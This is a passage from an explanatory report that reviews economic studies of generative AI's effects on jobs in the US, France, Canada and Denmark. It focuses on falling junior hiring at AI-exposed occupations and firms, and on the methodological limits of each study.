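Meng and Chen started with surveys of how much people use AI. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Each hour with AI thus saved a little over a third of an hour. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, an occupation whose workers spent 10% of their time using AI would lose about 3.6% of its jobs. Meng and Chen call this full conversion and express it as 0.36, the share of jobs lost divided by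 the share of working time spent using AI.

They then re-estimated two published null results, both from the main US household survey, and calculated the largest loss, on the same scale, that each could not rule out. This was 0.39 for a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale and 0.45 for one by the economist Bharat Chandar, a co-author of the ADP study. If every hour AI saved became a lost job, the losses would be 0.36 and 0.35 respectively. Neither comparison can therefore rule out that outcome, which would mean about 2.2 to 3.5 million lost jobs in a workforce of 160 million.

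The null results do rule out much larger effects. If each hour spent with AI eliminated a full hour of paid work, the figure would be 1, far above either limit. Smaller effects are hard to detect mainly because people have saved only a modest amount of time so far.

Better data could settle the question. In a third comparison, which covers 686 occupations, the standard error would have to fall by 51% to 64% before a null result could rule out full conversion. Standard errors usually shrink with the square root of the sample size, so this would take roughly four to eight times as much data.

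The 0.39 is close enough to 0.36 that different assumptions could reverse the conclusion. Meng and Chen assume that time spent with AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure and that employers respond the same way everywhere. They also acknowledge making several choices after seeing the results. They did not convert the 19% gap to their scale because their calculation leaves out occupations that account for 2.6% of employment in the ADP comparison's exposed group.

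### France and Canada

French evidence resembles the American findings on hiring. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Headcount could hold steady despite the fall in permanent hiring if fewer people are leaving their jobs or employers are using more temporary contracts.

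France's statistics office, INSEE, found that employment fell over two years in the most exposed industries, especially computer programming, while the value they produced rose. Adjerad and Vermersch (2026) of INSEE report that the decline in programming jobs mostly affected young people entering the field, as in the US. A slump would normally lower output too, so rising output fits better with higher productivity, whether from AI or from firms making fuller use of staff they hired during the pandemic.

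In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), the French Treasury (DG Trésor) notes a slowdown in young people's employment but concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's overall effect on jobs, partly because companies still make modest use of it. About two thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions, according to a survey that Genre and Parpais describe for the Banque de France.

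Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for the fall in youth hiring in Canada, according to a MoneySense headline (*Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' November 2026 report on the same study.

Canadian teenagers have done especially badly. Their unemployment rate rose from 12.6% in early 2023 to 20.3% in the second quarter of 2026, and about 91% of the increase came from greater difficulty finding work, according to CSLS (2026), an Ottawa research center. Young Canadians are concentrated in entry-level jobs such as cashier and shelf stocker, where vacancies have fallen faster than elsewhere, according to CSLS's *The Weakest Link*, but language models can do little of that work.

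Statistics Canada's earlier study found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) could not determine whether AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, population changes or trade tensions with the US caused the recent trends.

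The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations has risen since 2019, mainly because unemployed workers have had more difficulty finding jobs. Departures from jobs remained about as common as in less exposed occupations. An Irish government report found that employers have adjusted to AI mostly by changing how they hire rather than by displacing staff, according to Gizmodo.

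The gap in young workers' hiring between more and less exposed occupations depends partly on hiring in the less exposed ones. In ADP's sample, employers hired 10% more young workers in less exposed occupations. In Canada, employers hired fewer in those occupations too, so the same loss in exposed occupations would produce a smaller gap there.

### How many jobs the gap represents

The 19% gap compares two groups and doesn't show how many young people are out of work because of AI. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in late 2022, 57 were in exposed occupations and 43 in others. By June 2026 there were about 51 and 47, or 98 in total. If exposed occupations would have grown by 10% without AI, as the others did, there would have been 110 young workers, so AI reduced their employment by 12. If instead neither group would have grown without AI, and the others gained four workers only because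 young people who couldn't get jobs in exposed occupations took those jobs instead, then AI moved four people into different jobs and reduced the total by only two.

A loss of 12 jobs per 100 young workers would be possible given the survey figures for time saved. Young workers make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, so the loss would be less than 1.2% of all its jobs, while AI saved American workers 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. But employers would have had to turn more than half of that saving into reduced hiring of young workers. Over 90% of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported no effect on employment, which makes a loss that large doubtful.

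Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. Their study is strong evidence that young people in exposed office jobs have fallen behind at the firms ADP serves, and the link to automation use makes it plausible that AI is part of the reason. Comparing occupations can't show whether the firms that hired fewer beginners were the ones using AI, and the researchers couldn't check because the firms are anonymous in ADP's records.

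## Firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not

Some researchers use surveys and job advertisements to identify firms that use AI, then compare them with similar firms that do not. Suppose two accounting firms employ the same kinds of staff and face the same interest rates, but only one uses AI. If both cut junior hiring by 10%, AI is probably not the reason, although a comparison of accountants with electricians might have suggested that it was. If only the firm using AI cuts hiring, AI is a much better explanation.

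Differences between firms that adopted AI and firms that did not may have causes other than AI, because firms choose whether to adopt it. A manager who has decided to run the firm with fewer people may buy AI and freeze hiring in the same month, and might have frozen hiring anyway. Another may buy AI because the firm is expanding, which would make AI seem to create jobs. *Who Adopts AI* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) found that firm size and digital infrastructure predict which Danish firms adopt AI. Researchers can adjust for size, but they can't see managers' plans.

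Hiring at firms that adopt AI seems to depend a lot on why they adopted it. In March 2026 the European Central Bank reported that firms making significant use of AI were about 4% more likely than others to take on staff, a difference that came from small firms. The extra hiring was mainly at firms that used AI for research and innovation. Firms that used it mainly to cut labor costs tended to hire less and lay off more, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026). Only 15% of firms using AI named labor costs as a motive, so those that did had little effect on the average.

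Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, tried to remove the effect of firms' own choices by predicting European firms' adoption from the adoption rates of comparable American firms, which don't depend on European managers' plans. They estimated that AI raised output per worker by 4% and did not reduce employment. The method fails if something that leads similar firms on both continents to adopt AI, such as growing demand for their products, also affects their hiring.

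As with occupations, AI can affect the comparison group. If adopters hire because they win customers from rivals that then lay off staff, the comparison doesn't show whether total employment rose or fell.

### Denmark: new tasks, same hours

Denmark suits this research because its statistics office can link people's survey answers to their pay records. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks, customer support specialists and marketing staff. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. The researchers used monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

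A workplace counted as an adopter if its employees reported that it encouraged chatbot use, as about 43% of employers did. Within an occupation, firm characteristics explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement, so many similar firms had made different choices. This makes self-selection less of a concern, though firms that look alike in the records can still have different plans.

Using difference-in-differences, Humlum and Vestergaard found average effects on earnings and hours close to zero and could rule out any larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily chatbot users and for people who reported saving more than an hour a day. Chatbot users at workplaces that encouraged their use earned about 9% more than comparable people who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Total hours at these workplaces did not change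 relative to other workplaces.

The content of the work did change. About 17% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of AI at workplaces that promoted its use, compared with about 8% at workplaces that did not. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI output or making sure its use followed the rules, and many teachers now check homework for AI writing. Most users (85%) spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks. Their employers get more or different work from the same staff, a change that does not appear in pay records.

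Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, most clearly into IT support. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish employees. This fits Autor's argument that AI can help people do work they weren't trained for. But people often get a raise when they change jobs, and the comparison group wasn't limited to job changers who didn't use AI. Newcomers to an occupation may also find chatbots more useful, which could explain why users were more likely to have switched.

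Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment had fallen in several AI-exposed occupations in Denmark, as in the US, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. The early-career share of jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. The largest AI effect consistent with their estimate is a fall of a third of a point at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Since 43% of workplaces did so, an effect that large would lower the overall share by 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the decline.

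### Denmark: small firms that hired less

In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), economists at Denmark's central bank, found lower employment at Danish firms that adopted AI. They combined an official survey of firms' technology, which has asked about AI every year since 2022, with a register of every wage payment. They compared firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms that reported no AI use.

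Adopters were larger and employed more people in exposed occupations, so the researchers compared each firm with its own past. They fitted a trend to each firm's employment in 2021 and 2022, extended it, and measured how far later employment differed from it. They then compared these gaps between adopters and non-adopters in the same detailed industry and month.

A hypothetical firm with 50 employees has been growing by 10% a year, but grows by 6% a year after adopting AI. Three years after adoption it has about 60 employees, about 10% below the 67 it would have had on its earlier trend. A firm that does not adopt AI, and grows from 50 employees at a steady 3% a year, has about 55 and is exactly on trend. The adopter is below trend even though it has added twice as many people. This may explain how small firms that use AI can be more likely to hire in the ECB's data and below trend in the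 Danish data.

Relative to non-adopters, employment at the Danish adopters was 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, where employment was about 15% below trend because they hired fewer people, not because they dismissed more. At adopters, the number of employees with less than two years at the firm was about 24% below trend. Employment in the most exposed occupations was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in others, and the fall was sharper among young, university-educated workers. Wages did not change. Large adopters also moved jobs from exposed to less exposed occupations, but their total employment stayed on trend.

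The method's main weakness is its assumption that a firm's growth in 2021 and 2022 would have continued. Firms were then recovering from the pandemic, and some of the fast growers would have slowed down with or without AI. If fast growers were more likely to adopt AI, the method would attribute that slowdown to adoption. Adopters and non-adopters tracked their trends almost identically before 2023, but this is weak evidence for the assumption because the researchers fitted the trends to those same years.

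The size of the gap also depends on the method. In *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), an earlier version of the study, adopters' employment fell about 8% below trend over two years. The gap grew to about 14% when the researchers weighted non-adopters to resemble adopters in size, hours and pay. Most adoption studies use annual balance-sheet data. With that kind of data for the same firms, the result could be anywhere from an 8% loss to a 5% gain, so some earlier findings of no effect may reflect poor data. Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, since a firm's AI use and its staffing may both follow from an "overarching strategy".

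The shortfall in jobs at these firms hardly affects national employment. Only 15% of the surveyed firms used AI in 2023, and employment fell behind only at the smaller adopters. If those smaller firms employed 3% of Danish workers, a 15% shortfall would be less than half a percent of national employment, spread over almost three years. The national loss would be smaller still if the people they didn't hire found work at other firms. Signe Krogstrup, one of the central bank's governors, thinks they did, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026).

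### Why the Danish results differ

The central bank's data end later, but that explains only part of the difference. Bonin and colleagues already found a gap of 6% two years after adoption, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release.

A more important reason is probably that the researchers defined adopters differently. Bonin and colleagues compared firms that had adopted AI by 2023 with firms that reported no AI use. Humlum and Vestergaard relied on employers' policies in late 2024, so a workplace that began encouraging chatbots that autumn counts as an adopter for the whole two years. Their comparison group also used AI, since about 41% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had tried them for work. They were therefore comparing workplaces with more and less AI use, which makes any effect harder to detect.

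Firm size also matters, because if only small adopters lose jobs, the average effect depends on how much weight small employers get. Humlum and Vestergaard's 11 occupations also include teachers, whose numbers depend largely on the number of pupils. Bonin and colleagues measured whether a firm fell short of its own earlier growth, which can happen even when it grows as fast as its rivals. This difference in measurement probably explains less, because Humlum and Vestergaard's adopters and non-adopters had followed similar paths before ChatGPT.

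The studies' headlines differ, but neither finds an effect on wages, and both suggest that adoption explains only a minority of the decline in exposed jobs. Bonin and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the employment decline in exposed industries to adoption. The rest arose because those industries have more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI.

If the Danish estimate of a quarter also applied to the 19% gap among young workers that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in American payroll records, adoption would explain about 5 percentage points of that gap. This is only a rough guide, because the Danish estimate is for whole industries and the American one is for occupations and a single age group.

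### Junior jobs at American adopters

The US has no comparable link between surveys and pay records, so Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, identified adopters from their job advertisements. They searched nearly 200 million advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", then used a language model to pick out those recruiting someone to build generative AI into the firm's own work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such advertisement by March 2025, which gave 10,433 adopters among 281,111 firms.

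The researchers tracked junior and senior employment using LinkedIn profiles. Junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and non-adopters from 2015 to 2022. It then dropped at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than if it had kept pace with non-adopters. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters than at other firms, as it had since 2015. The result was similar when they compared juniors with seniors at the same firm, which removes the influence of anything that affects the whole firm equally, such as the loss of a large customer.

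As in Denmark, the decline came from reduced hiring. Adopters hired four fewer juniors a quarter than the comparison with non-adopters implied. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this a fall of about 80%, but they seem to divide by the average for all firms, about five hires a quarter. Adopters are much larger and hired roughly 15 juniors a quarter, so the fall was probably closer to 27%. That estimate also fits the employment figure better. Departures fell by about one a quarter, so adopters lost about three juniors a quarter on net. Over six quarters, that is about 8% of the roughly 225 juniors at an average adopter.

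Hosseini and Lichtinger tested other explanations for the decline. Before 2022, adopters had not cut staff more than other firms after unexpected interest rate rises. The decline also remained after they adjusted for industry trends that affect juniors and seniors differently, which should remove much of the effect of the technology sector's boom and bust. These checks don't directly address remote work, which Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, consider a rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. More than half of the adopters are in information or professional services, where working from home is common.

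Job advertisements are an imperfect way to identify adopters. A firm whose staff all use ChatGPT counts as a non-adopter if it never advertises for an AI specialist. Only 3.7% of the American firms qualified as adopters, whereas 43% of surveyed Danish firms reported using AI in 2025. If adopters miscounted as non-adopters also cut junior hiring, the estimate is too low. But firms that recruit AI specialists are probably reorganizing in other ways too, and the estimate could include those effects. Some of the advertisers are consultancies that install AI for other companies.

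There is some evidence that the advertisements identify real AI use. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share of LinkedIn job descriptions mentioning generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms.

Junior employment at adopters began to fall in early 2023, before most of them had posted their first AI advertisement. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, because hiring less now is cheaper than dismissing people later. Something else these firms had in common may also explain the early drop. The timing fits an effect of AI better in a second test, which measures time from each firm's first AI advertisement. Junior employment was stable relative to other firms for two years before the advertisement, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after two years.

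### Foreign affiliates in 41 countries

In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) also inferred AI adoption from job advertisements, but they tried to separate it from a firm's own staffing plans by studying multinational companies. For example, if a Portuguese office starts using AI because its German parent company adopted it, the office's own staffing didn't prompt the decision. Researchers can then compare that office with a similar one whose parent company hasn't adopted AI. The study uses 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries.

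The junior share of employment fell at the affiliates of adopting companies, mainly because the number of senior employees grew. If an office with 40 juniors and 60 seniors adds ten seniors, the junior share falls from 40% to about 36%, although no junior has lost a job. Cutting six juniors instead would lower the share by nearly the same amount, so readers can't tell the two cases apart from the share alone.

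Senior employment shifted toward occupations exposed to AI, while junior employment may have shifted away from them, though that estimate is less certain. Total employment and productivity may also have grown modestly. Self-selection could still affect these results even though the parent company decides whether to adopt AI. If a company adopts AI as part of a plan to move experienced staff abroad, its foreign offices will gain senior employees whether or not AI makes those employees more useful.

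### Jobs lost and jobs never added

The four studies give different answers on whether adopters are replacing junior workers.

| Study | Adopters | Total employment at adopters | Junior jobs at adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots | No change (effects above 2% ruled out) | No change in early-career share |
| Bonin and colleagues | Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 | 11% below trend, all at smaller firms | Larger fall among young graduates |
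| Hosseini and Lichtinger | US firms that advertised for AI specialists | Seniors kept growing | About 9% lower |
| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | Foreign affiliates of adopting companies | Possibly modest growth | Smaller share, mainly because senior jobs grew |

The American study has the best evidence that AI is displacing junior workers. Firms that adopted AI dropped tasks that AI can help with from their advertisements for junior jobs more than from those for senior ones, although the estimates are only marginally significant. Slower growth alone would give a firm less reason to change what it asks juniors to do.

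The central bank's results are in between. Smaller adopters mostly grew less than expected instead of dismissing people. The shortfall was more than three times as large in exposed occupations as in others, which suggests that the cause was AI, or a plan to shrink office work in which AI was one part. Weak sales are a less likely cause because they would probably have reduced hiring across the firm.

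In the 41-country study, juniors mostly missed out on growth that went to seniors, which supports neither displacement nor slow growth. This is compatible with the American result if AI makes experienced people more valuable everywhere but replaces beginners only at some firms. The shift toward seniors also helps explain why Bonin and colleagues found no loss at large firms, even though the American adopters were large, because total employment can stay on trend if senior jobs replace junior ones.

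Sales figures would help to separate the explanations. A firm that sells as much as before with fewer juniors has probably automated some of their work, while one that sells less may just need fewer people. The Danish monthly records cover jobs and pay but not sales. About half of the Danish adopters reported that AI had not yet been profitable, which makes it less likely that AI was already doing much of the missing employees' work. Some may have hired less because they hoped AI would soon do that work, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect of American firms. If it doesn't, some of the junior jobs could return.

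These comparisons will be harder to repeat for newer AI, including agents that work on their own. Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) reports that 59% of Danish firms use AI, and by 2025 Bonin and colleagues no longer considered the remaining firms a credible comparison group. Firms that still do not use AI probably differ from their rivals in ways that also affect whom they hire.
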